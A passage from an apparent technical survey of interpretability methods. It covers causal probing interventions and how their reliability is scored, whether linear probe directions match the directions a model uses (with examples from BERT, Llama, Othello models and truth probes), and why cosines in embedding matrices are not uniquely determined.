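Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, built such an edit from INLP and called it AlterRep. INLP supplies a set of perpendicular directions $w$, each of length 1, that point towards one value of the property. If $h_N$ is what remains of the representation after removing them all, the two edited versions are

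$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_w |w \cdot h|\, w \qquad\qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha \sum_w |w \cdot h|\, w$$

Every original classifier assigns $h^{+}$ to one class and $h^{-}$ to the other, and $\alpha$ sets how far the edit goes. In the earlier noun and verb example, the noun at (2, 1) had a classifier score of 10, and removal moved it to (0.8, −0.6), where the score is 0. With $\alpha = 1$, AlterRep moves it further, to (−0.4, −2.2), where the score is −10.

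One experiment tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the masked verb is outside the clause and should agree with "skater". If an edit makes BERT treat the verb as inside the clause, "are" should become more likely, because it agrees with "officers". The training sentences for iterative nullspace projection (INLP) were all in the past tense, where most verbs have the same form for singular and plural, so the directions it found were unlikely to encode grammatical number.

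BERT initially gave the wrong verb form a probability of about 8%. Editing a layer to mark the verb as inside the clause raised that probability by up to 14 points, with the largest effect at layer 7. Marking the verb as outside the clause lowered it by at most 2 points, but that probability was already low. On sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong form, marking the verb as outside lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points. Only edits to the middle layers had the predicted effects, although probes could decode the clause boundaries at every layer.

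The controls make this good evidence that BERT uses the property. Random directions didn't produce the predicted pattern, and the edit made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number or when there was no relative clause. The main reservation is the size of the edit, since Ravfogel and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$, which makes the encoded value four times as strong as in the original vector. They report similar trends at other settings, but BERT may still be responding to vectors unlike any it normally produces.

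### Scoring the edit itself

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose checking an edit before drawing conclusions from its effect on the model. They train validation probes that are not used to design the edit, and apply them to the representation before and after the edit. The probes measure the edit's completeness, which is how fully it changes the target property, and its selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. Selectivity in this sense is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's control-task selectivity.

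Let $\hat P$ be the validation probe's probabilities for the target property after the edit. For a counterfactual intervention, the goal $P^*$ gives the new value a probability of 1. For removal, the goal is an equal probability for each of the property's $k$ values. The formulas for completeness are

$$c_{\text{counterfactual}} = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*) \qquad\qquad c_{\text{removal}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

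In this section's remaining formulas, $\delta$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Selectivity compares the probabilities for another property before the edit, $P_j$, with those after it, $\hat P_j$:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\delta(\hat P_j, P_j), \qquad m = \max\left(1 - \min P_j,\; \max P_j\right)$$

The factor $m$ is the largest change that was possible, so $s$ runs from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of average completeness $C$ and average selectivity $S$:

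$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

Suppose an edit is meant to make a singular subject plural, and afterwards the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If the edit also lowers the probability that another noun is plural from 0.9 to 0.6, the distance is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67. Reliability is then 0.77. An edit that did nothing would have perfect selectivity, but its completeness and reliability would be close to zero.

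Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the grammatical number of "keys". The table gives results for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. The gradient methods edit the representation, within a fixed size limit, to make a nonlinear probe favour the new value. RLACE, a removal method, looks for the smallest set of directions to delete.

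| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient methods | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable at every layer. AlterRep was best in layers 10 to 12, but all three gradient methods beat it in layers 1 to 9. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in the earlier layers. The two removal methods came last in nearly every layer. AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so the gap between their scores, 0.83 and 0.46, comes from how each method uses them.

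### How circular is the evaluation?

This evaluation is somewhat circular because it uses one probe to check an edit designed with another. Canby and colleagues reduced the circularity by training the validation probes on different sentences, so an edit can't score well merely by changing the output of the probe used to design it. They also balanced those sentences so that the grammatical number of "boy" gave no clue to that of "keys", which left the validation probes no correlation between the two to learn.

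A validation probe can't show whether an edit changed the information that BERT uses. An edit to a decodable but unused copy of number could get a perfect completeness score. This is a real possibility, because Lasri and colleagues' combined probe found directions that carried number but had little influence at the verb. The selectivity score covers only one other property, so damage to tense or word meaning wouldn't lower it.

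Canby and colleagues partly acknowledge another problem with the removal scores. No English sentence has a subject without number, so the validation probe never saw such a vector in training. If it falls back on the base rate, it might call every edited subject singular with a probability of 0.7, about the share of singular subjects in the test set. Its answer would no longer depend on the sentence, so it would have no information about number left to use, yet completeness would be only 0.6 because the target probability was 0.5. INLP's score of 0.33 is lower still, so a fallback to the base rate can't fully explain it, but the scoring may account for some of the gap between removal and counterfactual edits. The comparison also left out mean projection and LEACE.

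Canby and colleagues also ran a check that didn't rely on probes. They fed the edited vectors back into BERT, which had chosen the right verb form 98.6% of the time before the edits. At most settings, AlterRep reduced this almost to zero, and more reliable edits generally lowered accuracy more. This is the best support for their scores. However, the check doesn't compare AlterRep fairly with removal, because successfully flipping a property should make nearly every answer wrong, while successfully removing it should leave BERT guessing and right about half the time.

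In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) change the representation in whichever direction most increases the score of, say, "are" relative to "is", without using a probe to design the edit. By Canby and colleagues' measures, this method was more reliable than earlier ones on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. But it is a poor test of whether the model uses a property such as grammatical number. At the final layer, the edit adds a multiple of the unembedding vector for "are" minus the one for "is", which would favour "are" even if the model had never used grammatical number.

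Researchers can also measure side effects in the model's answers, without a validation probe. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) does this for texts in which someone puts objects into boxes and takes them out. If an edit deletes the signal that an object has been removed, the model should list that object again and still list the others in the box. The paper scores the two outcomes separately and finds that only edits at the object's own token had the intended effect.

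*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* tests edits meant to swap one category for another in Llama 3.1 8B. It measures how often these edits spoil the model's correct answers about a third category at the same level of the hierarchy. The paper's own method scored 0.56 for causing the intended change and spoiled 21% of these answers. Directions from a linear classifier scored 0.35 and spoiled 19%, and a method based on averages scored 0.16 and spoiled 6%. The most effective method also spoiled the most answers, though only slightly more than the classifier's directions did.

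## Does a probe's direction match the one the model computes with?

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of representations. Training selects these weights only for how well they predict the labels, and the best weights for prediction also depend on whatever else the representation contains. The probe's direction may therefore differ from the one along which the model encodes the probed property. Researchers often assume that the two match, and edits such as AlterRep rely on this assumption.

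### Weights that cancel noise

Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. One records the signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance:

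$$x_1 = s + d \qquad\qquad x_2 = d$$

The best linear classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$, which leaves exactly $s$. Its weights, $(1, -1)$, are equal in magnitude, even though $x_2$ contains no signal. In another of their examples, the channel without the signal gets twice the weight of the channel that has it. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a filter, the weights that extract a signal, and a pattern, which records how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single signal, they prove that the pattern $a$ is proportional to $\Sigma w$, where $w$ is the filter and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. If $s$ has a variance of 1, $d$ has a variance of 4 and the two are uncorrelated, then

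$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern correctly shows the signal in the first channel only. When a least-squares classifier separates two classes, its pattern is proportional to the difference between the class averages, which is the direction that mean projection removes.

In a simulation with 64 channels, an unregularised classifier's weights correlated at 0.44 with the true pattern, and the best regularised weights at 0.76. The patterns computed from these weights correlated with the true pattern at between 0.96 and 0.99.

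The same algebra applies to the components of a model's representation. Like the probe, however, the model's later layers have to extract the property from a vector that also contains other information, so they may use weights like $(1, -1)$. "The direction the model computes with" can therefore mean the direction along which earlier layers write the property or the one along which later layers read it. In the example, raising $s$ by 1 moves the vector by $(1, 0)$, so an edit that imitates a change in the property should follow the pattern, even if the model reads the property with the filter.

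### Why low-variance directions get large weights

Probes that predict a number, such as a year, can also put weight on directions that don't cancel anything. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows why by describing the representations along their principal components. The coordinates along these components are uncorrelated, so the regression can find each weight separately.

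Let $z_j$ be the coordinate of example $j$ along one principal direction and $f_j$ the value to predict, both shifted to average zero. Ridge regression penalises large weights by a strength $\lambda$, so it minimises

$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_j z_j (w z_j - f_j) + \lambda w = 0$. Dividing by the number of examples $n$ turns the sums into a variance and a covariance, and solving for $w$ then gives

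$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary least squares.

A direction unrelated to the target will still have a small covariance with it in any finite sample, typically about $\sigma \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation along the direction, $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation, and $n$ is the sample size. Without a penalty, the regression divides this covariance by $\sigma^2$, so the weight is about $\sigma_f / (\sigma \sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks.

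For example, suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a variance of 1:

| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Weight, $\lambda = 0$ | Weight, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the target | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Unrelated | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Without the penalty, the probe gives the unrelated direction four times the weight of the related one, so it points 76° away from the related direction. This is hard to detect from the predictions because a typical coordinate along the unrelated direction is 0.01, which changes the prediction by only about 0.01, while the related direction changes it by about 0.5. With the penalty, the probe gives the unrelated direction almost no weight.

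### Finding a direction by its effects

To test whether this happens in practice, Emneby and colleagues needed a direction chosen for its effect on the model's output. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

DAS is based on swaps. A researcher runs a model on a "base" input and a "source" input, copies part of the internal state from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden units are

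$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q \qquad\qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the base has $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, and the source has both equal to 1. If $h_1$ stored $p$, copying it from the source should make the answer true. But the sum becomes $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the answer stays false. Rotating the two units by 20° gives new coordinates that equal $p$ and $q$ exactly, and swapping those always works. DAS uses gradient descent to find such a rotation, by adjusting it until the swaps have the predicted effects.

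Emneby and colleagues applied this to birth years in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and took the representation at the end of the name in layer 8. For each candidate direction, they replaced one person's coordinate along it with that of another person, the source, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. If the direction encodes the birth year, the model's predicted decade should change to the source's. The intervention error is the mean squared difference, in decades, between the new prediction and the source's actual decade.

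| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention error | Variance along it | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unregularised probe has the lowest prediction error, but swapping along its direction gives an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the model alone. Swapping along the ridge probe's direction or the DAS direction roughly halves that error. Even DAS leaves a typical error of about 25 years, so no single direction in this test gives full control over the predicted year.

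The ranking by prediction error uses the same prompts that trained the probes. When Emneby and colleagues tested the probes on a held-out fifth of the prompts, the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. An ordinary test on new data would therefore have identified the bad probe in Llama.

It would not have done so in their other experiment, on a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. There, the unregularised probe predicted the hidden states' probabilities on held-out sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, yet edits based on the unregularised probe had almost no effect on the output. This is better evidence that a probe can decode accurately, even on new data, from a direction that the network doesn't use.

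The size of the edits may explain some of the failure. Coordinates along a low-variance direction hardly differ between people, so swapping them barely changes the vector. In Llama, swaps along the ridge probe's direction were typically about 13 times larger than those along the unregularised probe's. The results show that natural variation along the unregularised direction has no effect, but they don't rule out an effect from larger edits. Keeping to natural values has an advantage, though, because extreme edits can activate pathways that a network doesn't normally use.

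Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ by its intervention error, as they did for the ridge probe in the table. Haufe and colleagues, however, conclude that regularisation doesn't make weights interpretable. The formula partly reconciles these positions. As the ridge penalty $\lambda$ grows, the variance in the denominator matters less, so the weights gradually change from a filter to the covariances, which are the pattern of a least-squares probe.

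But in Llama, the strongest penalties made the interventions worse again. A few very high-variance directions may be responsible. The largest principal component has a variance of 25,570, so sampling noise alone could easily give it a covariance of 1.8 with the target, while a direction with a variance of 3.83 couldn't have a covariance above 1.96 even if it predicted the year perfectly. Haufe and colleagues similarly warn that covariance can highlight a high-variance artefact that correlates only weakly with the target.

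DAS is a useful reference for a direction's causal effects, but it doesn't settle what the direction represents. Geiger and colleagues used it on a language model trained to judge entailment between sentences that differ in one word. The effects of the swaps perfectly matched those predicted by an algorithm with a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that the swapped part of the representation stored the identities of the two words separately, instead of the relation between them.

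### Using the difference between class averages

For properties with two values, the simplest alternative to a trained probe's direction is the difference between the class averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared this method with logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. They used both methods to find directions from statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then added each direction to LLaMA-2 models' activations at the end of a statement, or subtracted it, while the models classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model classified false statements as true as confidently as it normally does true statements, or the reverse.

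| Model | Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Class averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Class averages | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not reveal the large gap in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark's explanation resembles Haufe and colleagues' example. If another feature's direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights away from that feature to reduce interference. This separates the classes better but moves the probe's direction away from the one that encodes truth.

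Some of the gap may come from the length of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each edit so that the average false statement, once edited, would get the same probe score as the average true one. When the probe's direction is the difference between the class averages, the edit covers the full distance between them. When a logistic probe's direction is at an angle $\varphi$ to that difference, the edit's length is only $\cos\varphi$ times that distance. In the 70B model, the two methods performed about equally well.

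The edits show that these directions influence the answer, but not that they encode truth in particular. Marks and Tegmark also computed class averages for nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. In the 13B model, the direction from these averages scored 0.70 and 0.54, although a probe based on it identified truth poorly in general. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so this test can't easily separate them.

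Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found a similar advantage for class averages. They ranked the 768 components, or neurons, of a multilingual BERT's representations by a linear probe's weights, by how much each neuron helped a probe that assumes bell-shaped distributions (the Gaussian probe), and by how far each neuron's average differed between values of the property.

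Researchers usually judge such a ranking by training a probe on only the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov show that high accuracy on this test can come from a good probe rather than a good ranking. In some cases, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with neurons in random or even reversed order than the linear probe was with its own top-ranked neurons. The Gaussian probe also had lower control-task selectivity, so memorisation probably contributed to its accuracy.

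They then shifted the top-ranked neurons towards their average for another value of the property and counted how often the model produced the right word in the wrong form, such as "made" instead of "makes". For grammatical gender in Spanish, at layer 2, shifting 50 neurons chosen by class averages caused this error for 37% of words. The total error rate was 49%, so the edit also caused other mistakes. Setting 50 neurons to zero had almost no effect.

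Ranking neurons by class averages usually produced more of the intended errors with fewer neurons, though the linear probe's ranking did slightly better on English tense. But the comparison favours class averages, because the edit moves each neuron by the same difference that this ranking measures. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the two rankings did about equally well.

### The features behind a truth probe

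Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of what a truth probe reads affects the model's answers. They studied the truth direction from *Truth is universal* in Gemma 2 9B, while the model was under instructions to answer incorrectly. Their sparse autoencoder described each representation with a few of 16,384 learned features. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i$, the probe's score is approximately

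$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in $f_i$. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed the model's answer in 13% of cases, and removing 54 changed it in 27%. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily changed the answer in 6% of cases, and removing random features changed it in 1%. When they chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with answers changing in 12% of cases for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

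The low overlap is weaker evidence against the probe than it seems. Removing the 16 features with the highest sensitivity changed only 5% of answers, so the sensitivity ranking was no better a guide to behaviour than the probe's ranking. The probe's ranking, by $w \cdot d_i$, also leaves out $f_i$, so a feature can rank highly without ever being active. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for activity, removing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score changed 17.6% of answers. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1%, so the direction does affect the model's answers.

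Tiwari and colleagues left a logistic regression probe out of the main experiment because its most heavily weighted features changed with the strength of regularisation. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every setting. But of the 30 features it weighted most heavily without regularisation, 23 remained with weak regularisation, 18 with stronger regularisation and only 4 with the strongest.

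### Editing the board in Othello

The clearest case in which a probe's directions match the model's own comes from a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. Players of this game take turns placing black and white discs on a board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model only on lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules. Nonlinear probes could read the state of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%, while the error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%.

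Li and colleagues then edited the representations until the nonlinear probe's output changed for one square. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Random damage would be very unlikely to produce the correct moves for a board the model had never encountered, so this is strong evidence that the model uses the encoded board.

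The conclusion that the encoding was essentially nonlinear depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. This raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to 99.6%. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. No plane can separate the cases that meet this condition from those that don't, just as no plane can separate points whose two components have opposite signs from points whose components have the same sign. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same linear encoding in a separately trained model.

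Nanda and colleagues then edited the board by adding a probe's direction to the representation at each layer. Changing a disc's colour this way reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 from the nonlinear method. Erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

But the board doesn't explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the model often predicted all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Their edits still worked on 1,000 late-game positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model still responds to the board directions even when it may not need the full board.

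## Do distances and angles in an embedding matrix have a fixed meaning?

The unembedding matrix affects a model's predictions only through dot products with the final representation, and sets of vectors with very different angles can give the same predictions. Yet researchers often report that two directions in a model are 26° or 85° apart, or that two tokens have a cosine of 0.4, as if these numbers were facts about the model.

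### Many geometries for one set of predictions

Work on this question usually writes $\gamma$ for a token's unembedding vector and $\lambda$ for the model's final representation of the context. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and any vector $b$, and let

$$\gamma' = A\gamma + b \qquad\qquad \lambda' = A^{-\top}\lambda$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. The token's new logit is

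$$\lambda' \cdot \gamma' = \lambda^\top A^{-1}(A\gamma + b) = \lambda \cdot \gamma + \lambda^\top A^{-1} b$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it adds the same number to every logit and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, as Xiong notes in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026).

For example, suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0, and the context vector is (2, 1). The logits are 2 and 1. Now apply the shear

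$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with $b = 0$. The token vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their cosine rises to 0.71. The context vector becomes (2, −1), so the logits are still 2 and 1.

The shift $b$ can change the cosine even more. Adding (3, 3) to the original token vectors gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a cosine of 0.96. The logits become 11 and 10, but their difference is still 1, so the probabilities don't change.

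*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier proofs that these are often the only possible changes. Suppose two models produce the same probabilities and have the same number of dimensions. If one model's context vectors span the whole space, and the differences between its token vectors do too, then the other model must be a transformed version of it in this sense.

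### How much of this freedom a transformer has

The derivation assumes that the model can produce any $\lambda'$ it needs, but a transformer has to compute $\lambda'$ with its own layers. Many current models normalise the final representation with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its components and then multiplies each component by a learned scale. Apart from the learned scales, RMSNorm works the same way in rotated coordinates. *ARO* (2026) therefore describes how to rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to the running total without changing what the model computes. Rotations also leave cosines unchanged. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the components. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this step singles out one direction, so LayerNorm doesn't allow every rotation. *Signed-Permutation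 Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that if RMSNorm's learned scales stay where they are, then in general the only rotations left are those that reorder the components or flip their signs.

Two changes can still alter the cosines in a separate output table without altering the model's probabilities. The first is the shift, which requires no change to $\lambda$ when $A$ is the identity, so adding the same vector to every row of Llama 3's unembedding matrix gives the same probabilities. The second is to move the final learned scales into the matrix. Suppose the first component has a scale of 2, and two tokens have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Setting the scale to 1 and storing (2, 1) and (2, −1) gives the same logits but changes the cosine to 0.6.

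Weight tying restricts both changes because the same rows also serve as inputs, but it doesn't always prevent the shift. GPT-2 ties its tables but adds a learned position vector to each input row, so subtracting $b$ from every position vector would cancel the shift on the input side.

Training still picks one of these solutions. Weight decay, for instance, penalises large weights, so solutions that make the same predictions can have different training losses. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) cites *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) for the finding that gradient descent often produces a roughly Euclidean geometry, even though standard training objectives don't require one. The cosines in a trained model may therefore be informative, but only experiments can show whether they are.

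### The same problem in word embeddings

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, found the same freedom in word2vec and GloVe. These methods learn a table of word vectors $V$ and a table of context vectors $U$, and their training objectives depend only on the product $UV$. Replacing $V$ with $CV$ and $U$ with $UC^{-1}$ leaves that product unchanged for any invertible matrix $C$, but it preserves the cosines between word vectors only if $C$ is a rotation or reflection, possibly with a uniform change of scale. For vectors with $d$ components, there are therefore $d(d+1)/2 - 1$ independent ways to change the cosines without affecting the objective, or 45,149 when $d = 300$.

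Carrington and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing cosines with human ratings of word pairs. They searched for the best rescaling of the 300 components and also tried the constraint $VV^\top = I$, which makes the cosines unique. The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings.

| Vectors | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, as trained | 0.601 | 0.371 |
| GloVe, constrained | 0.641 | 0.402 |
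| GloVe, best rescaling found | 0.679 | 0.560 |
| word2vec, as trained | 0.700 | 0.441 |
| word2vec, constrained | 0.645 | 0.475 |
| word2vec, best rescaling found | 0.797 | 0.583 |

On WordSim-353, rescaling GloVe's components improved its score by almost as much as switching to word2vec would have. Carrington and colleagues warn that one embedding method may appear better than another largely because of which solution its training happened to reach. The rescaled scores are too optimistic because the search fitted 300 numbers to the same few hundred word pairs it was scored on. Carrington and colleagues acknowledge that a practical version would need separate test data.

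They also applied 1,000 random transformations to the GloVe vectors. The original vectors scored better than most of the transformed ones, so the solution that training produced was not random with respect to meaning.

### Does training with normalised vectors solve the problem?

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studied simple linear models that recommend items to users. Such a model learns two matrices and predicts from their product. If you multiply a column of one matrix by a nonzero number and divide the matching column of the other by the same number, the product doesn't change.

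Whether this makes the cosines arbitrary depends on how training penalizes large weights. If the penalty applies to the product of the matrices, every such rescaling is an equally good solution. In one case that Steck and colleagues work out, one rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, while another gives quite different values. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as weight decay does, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change the cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but their proofs cover only linear models.

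Bouhsine's reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), accepts the mathematics but blames the training objective rather than the cosine. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, rescaling the components would usually break that rule, so the optimiser can't do it. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed their directions.

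The proof requires the vectors to be sufficiently varied, a condition Bouhsine doesn't state. For example, if the only vectors are (±0.71, ±0.71), multiplying the first component by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 turns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). All four vectors still have length 1, but the cosine between these two rises from 0 to 0.5. Real vectors would rarely be this regular, so the result should usually hold for rescalings.

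Fixing the item vectors at unit length is less effective at ruling out other invertible matrices, which also leave the product unchanged. Steck and colleagues ran a simulation with 1,000 items and 50 components. A 50 × 50 matrix can change lengths and angles in 1,275 independent ways, but fixing the lengths of 1,000 items imposes at most 1,000 conditions, so some cosines would remain arbitrary. Systems such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, have much less of this freedom because they normalise the vectors on both sides and train on far more examples.

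Bouhsine's defence works best for models like CLIP and for sentence encoders trained with normalised vectors. It gives little support for using cosines from an ordinary language model's unembedding matrix, because the rows don't have to be the same length during training. Bouhsine lists normalising such vectors only after training among the cases where Steck and colleagues are right.

### The causal inner product

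Another option is to keep the trained vectors and change how one measures angles. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed this in 2024 for concepts with two values, such as male and female or English and French. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) summarises their definition, in which a concept has a direction in the unembedding space if differences such as "queen" minus "king" are all positive multiples of one vector. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other, as when someone translates a word without changing its gender. A causal inner product replaces the dot product and gives zero for the directions of any two causally separable concepts.

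Their concrete version uses $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary:

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that this equals the ordinary dot product after whitening, which multiplies every vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions.

This measure removes the arbitrariness described above. When $\gamma$ becomes $A\gamma + b$, the shift $b$ cancels out of any difference between token vectors, so a difference $u$ becomes $Au$. The covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, and

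$$(Au)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} (Av) = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

To check this with the earlier shear, suppose the vocabulary has four tokens at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their covariance is half the identity matrix, so the causal inner product of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0. After the shear these directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the ordinary cosine is 0.71. But the new covariance matrix and its inverse are

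$$\Sigma' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \Sigma'^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $(1, 0)\,\Sigma'^{-1}(1, 1)^\top = 2 - 2 = 0$, as before.

Carrington and colleagues tried nearly the same repair, the constraint $VV^\top = I$, but without first subtracting the average vector. It improved agreement with human ratings in three of their four comparisons and reduced it in the fourth, so a unique geometry isn't always a better description of meaning.

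Invariance doesn't determine a unique inner product either. Park and colleagues' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ counts every token equally, so a rare word fragment has as much influence as "the". Weighting tokens by frequency would give a different covariance matrix and different but equally invariant angles.

An inner product near zero is weak evidence that two concepts are separable. Golechha and colleagues argued in 2025 that almost any two directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions, and that whitening can itself produce this pattern. It is more informative to find that related concepts have clearly larger inner products than unrelated ones.

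According to *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Park and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity behaves much like the causal inner product in the Llama family. If so, cosines in those models are less arbitrary than the algebra allows, but the finding is weak evidence about other model families.

### Properties that every equivalent model shares

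Some claims about geometry don't require an inner product. Marconato and colleagues asked which linear properties, if they hold in one model, must hold in every model with the same next-token probabilities.

One is parallelism. The difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Multiplying both differences by $A$ keeps them parallel, and the shift cancels. Marconato and colleagues prove that, within the part of the space that affects predictions, the differences are parallel exactly when some nonzero number $\beta$ satisfies

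$$\log \frac{p(\text{easy} \mid s)}{p(\text{easiest} \mid s)} = \beta \, \log \frac{p(\text{lucky} \mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest} \mid s)}$$

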